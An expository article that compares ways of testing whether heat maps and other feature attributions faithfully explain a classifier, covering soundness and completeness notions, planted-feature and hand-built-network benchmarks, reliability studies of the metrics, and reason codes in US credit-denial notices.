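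A weak Morgana can make the measured soundness too low or too high, although Parcalabescu writes that it only makes the result pessimistic. The post counts an answer as sound only if Arthur abstains, so the measured soundness is too low when Morgana fails to remove the decisive sentence and Arthur correctly answers from it. If Morgana removes the decisive sentence but fails to find the most misleading selection of what remains, Arthur abstains easily, and both the measured soundness and the guarantee are too high. Theorem 2.11 includes α to correct for this second error.

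Other recent work applies the terms to language models' answers or arguments instead of selected features. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) tests language models as provers of mathematical statements. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model questions another before accepting its answer. The paper claims no formal guarantee. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, accepted answers were hardly more accurate than rejected ones. An adversary doesn't help much if the verifier knows too little to judge the evidence.

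### What the guarantee covers

All these systems train Arthur for the game, so someone who wants to know why an existing network classified a photograph as a boat would get an explanation of a different classifier. The theorem makes no assumption about how Arthur was trained, so an ordinary network could play Arthur. However, an ordinary network has never learned to answer "don't know", and Morgana could use masks like the one that got a CIFAR-10 bird classified as a frog. Soundness would probably be low and the bound useless. Wäldchen and colleagues accept that ordinary classifiers may be more accurate and easier to train than theirs.

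Within the game, the explanation is directly connected to the decision because Arthur cannot use features it never receives, though it may ignore some that it does receive. Merlin's choice depends on the whole input and, in the training procedure of Wäldchen and colleagues, also on the true label. Completeness measured with a Merlin that uses the true label therefore does not estimate accuracy on new inputs whose labels are unknown. For those inputs, Merlin would have to learn to select features without the label, or try each class in turn and check which one Arthur accepts.

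The guarantee also concerns how informative a feature is about the class, not whether it causes the class. If every boat in a dataset is on water and no other photograph contains water, then water has perfect precision. Morgana cannot find it in the other class, so Arthur can safely accept it as evidence of a boat. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that a selected feature is usually either informative in the real world or misrepresented in the dataset. An explanation can therefore reveal a biased dataset, but only if someone notices that the selected feature is strange.

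Turan and colleagues measured this weakness with a version of CLEVR-Hans3 in which irrelevant properties, such as the colour of a cube, predicted the class during training but not in the final test. The accuracy of the network trained with the game fell from 99.4% on images with the shortcut to 94.2% on images without it. A similar concept-based network trained without the game fell less, from 98.7% to 95.0%. When 5% of the training images were free of the shortcut, accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points with the game and 2.3 without it. Morgana can exploit a shortcut only if the data include images in which it points to the wrong class.

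## Do soundness scores show which features the network used?

The three notions of soundness examine different things, and only two of them apply to a network that already exists.

| | Proof-style | Set-based | Game-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test examines | An attribution method's heat maps for every label | Heat maps for one label per image, across a dataset | A classifier that receives only selected features |
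| What counts as unsound | A high retention score for a label the network rejects | High scores on features that add no accuracy | An adversary convincing the classifier of a wrong class |
| Is the network fixed? | Yes | Yes | No, the classifier learns the game |
| What a good score implies about use | The method's masks rarely justify answers the network rejected | Most of the score lies on features that raised accuracy when they appeared | The classifier had nothing else to go on, though it may have ignored some of what it received |

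No entry in the last row means that the network used every highlighted feature. The small either-feature model, which outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1 and ignores x₃, shows why.

### An unused feature with perfect scores

On the input (1, 1, 1), the model outputs 1, so f is 1 for the label 1 and 0 for the label 0. Hidden features become 0. The retention test then gives these probabilities:

| Label | Ranking | Top 1 kept | Top 2 kept | All kept | g | f |
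|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | ⅓ | 0 |
| 0 | x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second ranking is wrong, because it places the unused x₃ above x₂. It still gets the same perfect proof-style scores as the first.

A method that makes the best possible case for the label 0 will rank x₃ first, since x₃ is the only feature that doesn't count against that label. Its retention score is ⅓ although f is 0, so with ε₂ at 0.001 its soundness is only 0.003. A method that explains the label 0 by reusing its ranking for the label 1 has a retention score of 0 and perfect soundness. The extra check that Gupta and colleagues designed against such reuse doesn't help here, because it skips labels with a probability below 1%. A method can therefore get perfect soundness while ranking an unused feature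 above a used one and making no attempt to explain the label 0.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this gap in an appendix. An axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues requires a score of zero for any feature that the network's function does not depend on. Completeness and soundness do not capture that axiom, so Gupta and colleagues advise against using them alone.

The set-based procedure can detect that x₃ is unused only if x₃ appears early enough. Suppose a heat map gives x₁, x₃ and x₂ the scores 5, 3 and 2, and the procedure reveals one feature at a time until the model answers correctly. It stops after x₁ and reports a soundness of 1 without testing x₃. If the heat map ranks x₃ first, revealing x₃ changes nothing, and the procedure correctly marks it as non-predictive. If the procedure always revealed every feature, it would mark x₃ in the first heat map, but it would also wrongly mark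 x₂, because the answer is already correct when x₂ appears. It would then report a soundness of 0.5, while the true share of the score on used features is 0.7.

The game can also allow x₃ into the explanation. Suppose the two classes are the model's two outputs, and Merlin shows two features per input. For (1, 1, 1), Merlin can show x₁ and x₃. Arthur answers "1" whenever it sees that x₁ or x₂ is 1, and "0" only when it sees that both are 0. Morgana can never produce either kind of evidence for the wrong class, so completeness and soundness are both perfect. Arthur did not use x₂ on this input, because it never received it, but the explanation still includes x₃, which Arthur ignored.

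Proof-style soundness is best understood as a test of the argument that if the output stays the same when only certain pixels remain, those pixels are the reason for it. If a method can use this argument to support both "bird" and "frog" for the same image, the argument is poor evidence for either. A high soundness score shows that this rarely happens, which is useful to know but does not show that the network used the pixels.

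### Network, method or infill?

A low soundness score does not show what went wrong. In the toy model, the score is low because of the infill. Zeros are evidence for the label 0 in this model, so hiding x₁ and x₂ by setting them to 0 adds evidence for that label. If each hidden feature is instead set to 0 or 1 at random, keeping x₃ alone produces the output 0 only a quarter of the time, and g falls from ⅓ to 1/12. If hidden features are set to 1, g is 0 and the same ranking is perfectly sound.

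In a rough comparison based on Gupta and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results for real networks, the way the method searched for masks affected soundness much more than what filled the hidden pixels. With gray infill, the strongest total-variation penalty raised soundness by 0.47. Replacing the gray with other photographs raised it by only 0.03 to 0.07 at each level of smoothing.

The network can also be at fault. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, to make a network give a wrong answer. Searching for a frog mask is a similar attack, except that the attacker can only replace pixels with gray. But a wrong answer need not be a defect when the mask hides most of the picture, and no answer is correct when it hides the bird completely. If the bird is still plainly visible and the network answers "frog", the network has made a mistake, and it would be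 unfair to blame only the attribution method.

Whether masks that fool the network exist depends on the network and the infill, but a user sees one only if the attribution method produces it. Gradient × input came close to the best soundness score on Imagenette, perhaps partly because it doesn't search for masks and so never tries to find ones that would fool the network. A method can thus score well on proof-style soundness because its search is weak, much as a weak Morgana makes Arthur look harder to fool than it is.

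Gupta and colleagues also cite 2019 work by Ignatiev and colleagues that formally connects explanations and adversarial examples. A set of features is a guarantee if their values fix the answer whatever values the other features take. Any change that produces a different answer must therefore alter at least one feature in every guarantee. In the toy model, {x₁} and {x₂} are both guarantees of the output 1, so an attacker has to change both. The frog mask must likewise have hidden part of every set of pixels that guarantees "bird". Passing a retention test is a much weaker condition than being a guarantee, because the test checks the kept pixels with only one infill, and a mask can pass with gray but fail with almost every other infill.

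Running the same search on several networks, and several searches on the same network, would help show whether poor soundness comes from the network or the search. If soundness varied mainly between networks, the networks would be the main cause. But these comparisons would not show which features a network used on the original image. That requires cases in which researchers already know those features.

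### Planting the evidence

One way to obtain such cases is to alter a dataset so that a network cannot do well without a particular feature. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, did this with photographs of easily confused bird species:

1. Take two species and assign each photograph a new label, positive or negative, by the toss of a coin. The bird now carries no information about the label.
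2. Add an artifact to every positive photograph, such as a watermark, blur or a change in brightness.
3. Train a new network and keep it only if its test accuracy exceeds 95%.
4. Calculate the share of the heat map's total score, ignoring signs, that falls inside the region where the artifact can appear.

A network that ignored the artifact would be right about half the time, so one with 95% accuracy must be using it. The share in step 4 should then be close to 100%, however small the region is. For a random heat map, the share would equal the region's share of the image.

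Of 100 networks, 70 passed the accuracy requirement. None of the five attribution methods consistently placed close to 100% of its score on pixels inside the region. SHAP, a Shapley-based method, did best. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69% of its score there, which is clearly better than chance.

Some of that third may be legitimate. A pixel outside the region carries no information about the label by itself, but a network may need it for comparison, for instance to judge whether a patch is unusually bright. Hooker and colleagues' linear model similarly used uninformative features to cancel out noise. This explanation is less convincing for a watermark, which a network can recognise without its surroundings.

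The methods also often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network can learn that no watermark means negative, and then the empty corner is the reason for a negative answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the same region in both classes. They also tracked the networks during training, when rising accuracy implies growing reliance on the artifact. The share of attribution in the artifact's region rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP worked better for more visible watermarks, although people need the most help with artifacts they can't easily see.

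Their tests on text were even less favourable. They changed every article in a set of beer reviews to "the" if the randomly assigned label was positive and to "a" if it was negative. The network's accuracy was over 97%, so it was clearly using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention weights. In a harder version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label. Averaged over 11 training runs, these articles received 12.0% of the attention, and the uninformative ones in the first half received about 12.6%.

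Step 1 is essential. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier benchmark in which the background of each photograph matched the label perfectly. Its designers expected a correct heat map to highlight only the background. But a network trained on that dataset could classify the photographs using the animal alone, the background alone or both, so a correct heat map could also highlight the animal.

### Building the network by hand

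Even when researchers design the whole dataset, they can't be sure which features the network will use. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on synthetic images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both indicated the class. The network reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. A heat map that correctly left out the centre would have received a lower score.

This is why they set the weights of their colour-counting network by hand. To recognise a colour, the network combines three detectors, one each for red, green and blue. Each outputs 1 if its value is exactly right and 0 otherwise:

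match = max(0, red detector + green detector + blue detector − 2)

The result is 1 only if all three values are right. The network then adds up the matches for each colour, so every matching pixel counts equally. Zhang and colleagues took the harmonic mean of precision and recall and required at least 0.5 for a pass.

| Method | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | with the true background colour as baseline | with a black baseline |
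| DeepSHAP | when the test ignored signs | when the test separated pixels for and against the answer |
| LIME | with two of three ways of dividing the image into regions | with the third |

The background colour was (20, 20, 20) on a scale from 0 to 255, so the black baseline was only slightly wrong, but that was enough to make Integrated Gradients fail. This result is worrying because an ordinary photograph has no true baseline. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their influence wrong.

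Passing the test proves little, because a method that passes on one network might still fail on another. Zhang and colleagues present the test only as a way to expose bad methods. They also acknowledge that their network, which has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, does not fully resemble a trained one.

They used the same network to check the tests themselves. Sensitivity-N, which hides random sets of pixels and correlates the change in output with the sum of their scores, ranked the attribution methods most accurately. Its rank correlation with the known answer was 0.81, but it fell to 0.65 when the network responded unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. Retention and deletion tests did worse in both cases, plausibly because they work down a single ranking of pixels from the top, while Sensitivity-N checks scores from the whole heat map.

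*FunnyBirds* (2023) provides a middle ground between tests on photographs and tests on hand-built networks. Its dataset contains 50,500 computer-generated images, 500 of them for testing, of 50 invented bird species. Each complete bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and researchers can remove any of these parts from the scene. Removing the beak, for example, produces a picture of a bird without a beak instead of a bird with a gray patch on its face, which avoids most of the trouble with infill. Five parts give only 32 combinations, so a researcher can run a network on all of them and find every sufficient or necessary set of parts without a search. The results still show only how the output depends on the parts, not how the network computed it.

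### Winning on your own dataset

Li and colleagues object that the choice of planted feature can determine which method scores best. They made two versions of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. One had square patches with numbers that indicated the class, and the other had horizontal stripes that encoded the class in binary. They designed an attribution method for each version. The method for the first favours squares, and the method for the second spreads scores evenly across rows. On their own datasets, the methods placed 92% and 93% of their scores on the planted features. When each was tested on the other dataset, one method's share fell to 60% and the other's to 31%.

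The method that favours squares also did best in a ROAD test on the dataset with numbers, particularly when the test hid much of the image, but it did worst on ordinary CIFAR-100. Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, which nobody had tailored to either dataset, also ranked in a different order on the two. Li and colleagues conclude that planted features make the task much simpler, and that the results may not carry over to datasets without them.

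This is a strong objection to using planted features to rank methods, but a weaker one to using them to detect failures. If a method overlooks a watermark that a network is known to rely on, its defenders need a reason to expect better results on a photograph, where nobody can check them. A developer can also choose planted features that resemble the suspected problem. Zhou and colleagues recommend such a trial run, on a network guaranteed to use a known feature, before analysing the real network.

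### Scrambling the network

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed another check, which doesn't require a known correct answer. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and tested whether the heat maps changed. If a method produces much the same map for the trained and randomized networks, the map cannot explain what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

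The centred blob was slightly more sound than a random ranking on Imagenette, but it would fail the scrambling check because it doesn't depend on the network's weights. Gupta and colleagues applied a version of this check to their own method by randomising the last layer of a ResNet-18. The maps looked less coherent afterwards, but the team judged this only by eye.

Passing this check means little, because a method only has to respond to the weights in some way. A method that ranked features using a random number generator seeded with the weights would pass, since scrambling the weights would completely change its ranking. Gevaert and colleagues leave the check out of their benchmark because it only gives a pass or fail and doesn't measure quality.

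### Testing the tests

Since the tests so often disagree, researchers have also begun to study how reliable they are. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed the idea from psychology in 2020. Psychologists can't observe a trait such as anxiety directly, so they check whether their tests at least give consistent results. Applied to heat maps, this leads to three checks:

- Does a test rank the attribution methods in the same order on different images?
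- Does a test give low scores to the same images, whichever attribution method produced the heat maps?
- Do two tests that supposedly measure the same quality agree?

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, treat each image as a judge who ranks the methods, and measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

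A value of 1 means all images produce the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than random ones would. A good test must be reliable, but a reliable test can still measure the wrong thing.

Fresz and colleagues apply versions of the first two checks to their own tests, which use mosaics of four photographs, two of them from the target class. They count positive scores on those two as correct and positive scores on the others as mistakes. This assumes that the network finds evidence for a class only in photographs of that class, which is doubtful because of overinterpretation. They describe work by Rao and colleagues that makes this assumption true by giving each photograph its own output layer with no access to the other photographs, so any score on another photograph is certainly an error.

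Gevaert and colleagues extended Tomsett and colleagues' analysis to more tests and eight datasets. They confirmed that the tests seem to measure different things, and found that results on one dataset don't necessarily hold on another. The scores published by Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet show how large the disagreements can be. These are five of the eight methods, with their rank among all eight in brackets:

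| Method | Retention (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ROAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 (1) | 0.134 (6) | 0.170 (2) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 (3) | 0.169 (7) | 0.201 (4) |
| Occlusion | 0.501 (6) | 0.088 (3) | 0.238 (6) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.500 (7) | 0.059 (1) | 0.292 (7) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 (8) | 0.101 (4) | 0.447 (8) |

Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between retention and deletion is −0.62, so a method that does well on one tends to do badly on the other. Some disagreement is expected because retention tests sufficiency and deletion tests necessity. The correlation of −0.33 between deletion and ROAD is more surprising, since both tests hide the top-ranked pixels first and differ mainly in the infill. Integrated Gradients ranks first in deletion but seventh in ROAD, probably because its high-scoring pixels are usually scattered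 and ROAD's infill restores scattered pixels easily.

None of these reliability studies tested proof-style or set-based soundness. Both measures depend on how networks respond to partly hidden images, so there is little reason to assume that they would be much more reliable.

Tests for language models have similar problems. Zaman and Srivastava used their edited models to evaluate seven faithfulness metrics for written explanations. For each pair of explanations, one faithful and one not, they checked whether a metric scored the faithful one higher. No metric beat the 50% expected from guessing on all four tasks with both main models, which had 7 and 9 billion parameters. One metric replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and measures how much the answer changes. On fact-checking questions, it scored the faithful explanation higher 82% of the time for one model and 28% for the other.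 The metrics did not consistently do better on larger models, up to 72 billion parameters.

Some of the lowest results are weaker evidence against the metrics than they appear. A metric that returns only "faithful" or "unfaithful" often rates both explanations the same, and a tie counts as a failure. When Zaman and Srivastava let one such metric return a graded score, its success rate on fact-checking rose from 3% to 75%. Some of the answers treated as known are also uncertain. On the analogy questions about capitals and cities, the edited models gave a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to its rival less than half the time, which suggests that many of the edits did not fully work.

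### What the scores alone cannot reveal

Even with better tests, some questions could not be answered from the scores alone. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, proves this for methods that satisfy the completeness axiom and are linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The completeness axiom requires the scores to add up to the change in output from a baseline. Linearity means that each feature's score for a sum of two models is the sum of its scores for the individual models.

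A model with one feature is enough to see the problem. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0, and compare three functions:

| Function | Score under the completeness axiom, F(1) − F(0) | Output if x rises to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| F(x) = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F(x) = 5x(x − 1) | 0 | 0.55 |
| F(x) = −5x(x − 1) | 0 | −0.55 |

The first function ignores the feature, while the other two respond strongly to it in opposite directions. Any method that satisfies the axiom must give the feature a score of zero in all three. A score of zero therefore doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature, and the paper shows that a positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output. If the class of models is rich enough, someone who sees only the scores can in general do no better than guess how the model would respond to a change near the input.

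The theorems depend on that richness. The last two functions in the table have to fall and rise again, or rise and fall, between the baseline and the input. A straight line cannot do this, so for linear models the scores determine the response. Neural networks can, but the theorems do not show how often trained ones do. The theorems also don't cover the plain gradient, which correctly distinguishes all three functions at x = 1 but describes only the effect of very small changes to the input.

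*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. The toy model shows roughly why. Hiding x₁ or x₂ alone doesn't change the output, but hiding both lowers it by 1. The two features' scores can't both be 0 and also add up to 1. A single score for the group {x₁, x₂} avoids this problem, and *Sum-of-Parts* proves a positive result for grouped scores.

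The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues don't apply to retention, deletion and soundness tests, because these tests run the network on altered inputs instead of relying on the scores alone. But someone who wants to know whether a network relies on a watermark can remove the watermark and look at the output, without a heat map. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends this kind of direct testing once the question is specific enough. A heat map is therefore most useful earlier, before anyone has thought of the watermark.

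## Which tests fit which use of an explanation?

Two tests of a heat map can disagree even if neither is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues show this using a model with four input features, each 0 or 1. The input is (1, 1, 1, 1), and hiding a feature sets it to 0.

| Features hidden | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 20 | 8 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 7 |

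They compare three heat maps for this input:

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests how well the scores predict changes in the output. In this example, each score should equal the drop in output when only that feature is missing, and infidelity is the average squared error. The drops are 12, 3, 2 and 1, which the first map matches exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The second map's errors are 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 25.5.

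Sufficiency measures the drop in output after keeping only the top two features, and comprehensiveness measures the drop after hiding them. With only features 1 and 2 visible, the output falls from 20 to 1, so the first map's sufficiency is 19.

A different map scores best on each test, and the map with a perfect infidelity score ranks last on the other two. Removing only feature 1 lowers the model's output more than removing any other single feature, but features 1 and 2 barely raise the output without the others. Revealing a feature never lowers the output, so the model isn't erratic.

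### Three choices in every test

Shanklin and colleagues describe a test of faithfulness by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response of the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They call this description the faithfulness functional:

faithfulness = combination, over the altered inputs x′, of [assessment of s(x) and s(x′)]

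Here s is the model's score for the output that needs explaining.

| Test | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Only the top k features kept, for many k | High output | Average |
| Deletion | The top k features hidden, for many k | Low output | Average |
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The output changes by the amount the scores predict | Average |
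| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features hidden, all of the same size | The output falls more when the hidden scores have a larger total | Correlation |

The functional describes only part of the proof-style test. For one label, the test's retention score is the first row of the table. But the functional keeps the label fixed at the network's prediction and evaluates one explanation at a time, while proof-style soundness takes the worst result over the heat maps for all labels. The functional would need a fourth choice to describe that step, because the step compares labels instead of altered inputs.

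The functional also excludes ROAR, which trains a new network. It excludes the set-based soundness test too, because that test uses the network's accuracy to decide when to stop revealing pixels, and Shanklin and colleagues require the altered inputs to be chosen without using the model's responses.

Some researchers argue that most disagreement about explanations arises because people don't specify what an explanation is meant to show. Highlighting a set of words could mean that those words are enough to produce the output, or that the output depends on them. Either can be true without the other, so which one to test depends on how people will use the explanation.

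This argument assumes that the model's outputs determine whether a claim is true. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the internal computation would reject every test in the table, because the two programs for the either-feature model would get identical scores on all of them, even though one program never reads x₂. Shanklin and colleagues recognise this as a rival idea of faithfulness, and no choice within the functional can satisfy it.

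### Reasons for refusing credit

A legal requirement can narrow the choice of test. Since the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, US lenders that refuse credit have had to give the principal reasons. These reasons are meant to discourage discrimination and help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the rule, gives its official interpretation in *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. But the notice need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB also considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.

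Lenders may choose their reasons for denying credit in several ways. One method picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who just passed. Another uses the average for all applicants. These two methods can give different reasons. Suppose an applicant is 20 points below the just-passed average on credit history and 15 below it on recent credit inquiries. Compared with all applicants, the same person is 25 points below average on credit history and 30 below on inquiries. The main reason is then credit history under the first method and inquiries under the second.

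Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a procedure developed at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it:

1. Combine closely related measures, such as several measures of late payment, into one factor.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Starting from the reference, switch the factors one at a time to the applicant's values. Record how much each switch raises the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of default.
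4. Average each factor's contribution over all possible orders.

The factors with the largest averages then become the reasons in the notice. These averages are Shapley values, which satisfy the completeness axiom because they add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the reference.

In an example with simulated customers, the model refuses anyone whose probability of default exceeds 25%. One applicant has a probability of 29.4%, and the reference profile has 1.6%. Their log-odds differ by 3.24. The applicant's short credit history accounts for 1.93 of this, recent inquiries for 1.17, and everything else for 0.14.

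Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting justifies some choices of reference but not this one, which sets every measure to its 75th percentile. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so it should compare the applicant with someone close to the standard for approval. This reference is far from that standard. The cut-off is a default probability of 25%, or log-odds of −1.10, and the applicant's log-odds are −0.88. The applicant missed approval by 0.22, but the procedure explains a gap of 3.24, about 93% of which lies between the reference and the cut-off. The procedure would work equally well with a reference near the cut-off, and using one could change the order of the reasons.

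The treatment of factors that act together is harder to justify. In another example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) raise the log-odds by 4 only when they occur together. Late payments and inquiries have separate effects.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Improvement if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
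| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the utilisation figure were a mistake in the applicant's record, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would help can also fail, as in the either-feature model. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice.

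Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of reasons, the bank's procedure selects the notice that scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation, so the procedure measures a definite property of the model. But the rules don't define principal reasons as the largest shares of a gap in log-odds, and the lender would have to defend that interpretation. Shanklin and colleagues leave the other two choices, what counts as favourable and how to combine the results, for future work.

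Grouping the measures can also change the notice. For Nair and colleagues' second applicant, who has a default probability of 85.8%, length of credit history ranks third among the ten separate measures, behind two measures of late payment. After grouping, it ranks second, so a notice with two reasons would mention it only if the bank groups the measures. But grouping makes the reasons less specific. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large contribution from a group of credit-card measures doesn't show whether the problem is high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

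### False highlights and missed features

A credit notice breaks the rules if a reason is wrong or missing. In other uses of explanations, one of these errors is often worse than the other.

| Use | Costly error | Score that exposes it | Score that can overlook it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a spurious cue | The map highlights a feature that the network ignores | Set-based soundness | Retention score |
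| Reviewing a medical scan | The map leaves out a feature that the network relies on | Set-based completeness | Retention score and proof-style completeness |
| Explaining a refusal of credit | Either error | Both set-based scores | The total of the contributions |

Suppose a heat map highlights a watermark that the network ignores. A developer may remove watermarks from thousands of training images and retrain the network without fixing the real cause of its mistakes. A set-based soundness test can catch the false highlight, because revealing the watermark doesn't raise accuracy.

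When a developer wants to find the cues that cause a network's mistakes, the test should measure agreement with the network's own answer, because a test based on accuracy would classify those cues as non-predictive. Proof-style soundness adds a useful check on whether the attribution method can find equally good support for a label that the network rejected.

False highlights do less harm if the developer can delete the watermark from a few images and rerun the network before changing anything. A missed cue may then be the worse error, because the developer won't think to test it.

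In clinical review, an explanation that misses a feature can directly mislead the clinician, as in the brain scans where sufficient sets covered only some of the bleeds. A map that marks only one bleed can still have perfect proof-style completeness, because one bleed may be enough for the diagnosis. Deleting the marked bleed exposes the omission, because the model's output stays high while the other bleeds are visible.

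Li and colleagues recommend methods with high set-based completeness, such as Extremal Perturbation, for clinical medicine, and IBA or Grad-CAM where false highlights would be harmful. They ranked the methods on one network and everyday photographs, so a hospital would have to repeat the tests, including the one for soundness, on its own network and scans.

A lender could apply a simple deletion test to each credit denial notice by replacing the applicant's values for the named factors with those of someone who was barely approved. If the model still refuses the application, the notice may have omitted a principal reason. Passing this test wouldn't show that every named factor mattered, so the lender would also have to test smaller sets of them.

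### What an evaluation should report

A report on an attribution method can avoid many of these problems by following six steps:

1. State the claim before choosing a test. "These pixels are enough" calls for retention, while "the output depends on these pixels" calls for deletion.
2. Score several labels, including a random sample of unlikely ones. The most serious failures of soundness involve labels that the network rejects.
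3. Include a random ranking, a centred blob and a version of the method that uses the same mask for every label. Their results on Imagenette show how well a map can score without explaining the label in question.
4. Repeat the test with different infills, such as gray and pixels from other photographs. If the ranking of methods changes, the infill is partly responsible for the result.
5. Publish all thresholds and the range of mask sizes. Without them, readers cannot compare soundness scores from different studies.
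6. Give completeness and soundness separately. An average allows a high score on one to hide a failure on the other.

In the desk photograph example, averaging the two scores would put method C (0.79) ahead of method B (0.72), but would hide that B exaggerates the evidence for "desktop computer" and C doesn't search for any.

Sarpong and Commey propose a longer checklist for studies that use additive attributions, which are heat maps whose scores divide up a prediction. Its ten items cover the question, the method and the evidence. They include several things the six steps omit, such as how the study groups features, how many random samples it uses, and whether the maps change when the network's weights are scrambled. The checklist also requires studies to report at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, which is how little the map changes when the input changes slightly.

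But a study can satisfy this checklist without providing any evidence of soundness. One of Sarpong and Commey's worked examples explains only the predicted class of an image classifier and reports a retention score of 0.74. The centred blob also scored 0.74 on Imagenette. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the images and infill differ. But without a baseline, a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is a good score.

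The checklist also requires authors to state their choices, but not to justify them. In its example of a credit model, the reference is a sample of 1,000 records from the training data. Stating that satisfies the checklist, but a lender that used the same reference for denial notices would also have to explain why it didn't compare applicants with people who were barely approved.

### Are the tests reliable enough?

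Some researchers doubt that any of these tests should guide such choices. Shanklin and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that some measures of faithfulness are too unreliable to use in practice, and Azzolin and colleagues questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible goal for some graph neural networks, which process data about connected objects.

Fresz and colleagues point out that researchers use heat maps to check networks, tests to check heat maps, and reliability studies to check the tests, without knowing the right answer at any level. Fresz and colleagues also admit that a map could get a perfect score on their own mosaic tests by highlighting just one pixel in the right photograph.

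Shanklin and colleagues answer part of this criticism well. In their four-feature example, the tests disagree even though there is no noise or estimation. Disagreement between a test of sufficiency and a test of necessity is therefore not evidence that either test is unreliable.

The tests also vary in reliability, which researchers can measure before depending on them. In the mosaic experiments, Krippendorff's alpha for the ranking of methods by precision was 0.71 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but below 0.6 on every dataset for VGG11, a smaller network. Fresz and colleagues conclude that their tests can help people choose a method for a particular network and dataset if they use more than one test. Without tests, people would probably choose the maps that look most convincing, and so judge plausibility rather than faithfulness.

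The sceptics have a stronger case when tests that differ mainly in their infill (the values that replace removed features), such as deletion and ROAD, rank the attribution methods differently. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of infill is part of what an explanation claims or part of how that claim is measured.

How much the choice of infill (the values that replace hidden inputs) matters probably depends on how the explanation is used. In a credit notice, the reference profile serves as the infill and is part of the claim, because comparing an applicant with someone who was barely approved answers a different question from comparing them with an ideal applicant. For a photograph, few users care whether the hidden pixels are gray or blurred, so if that choice reverses the ranking of two methods, the test gives no good reason to prefer either.
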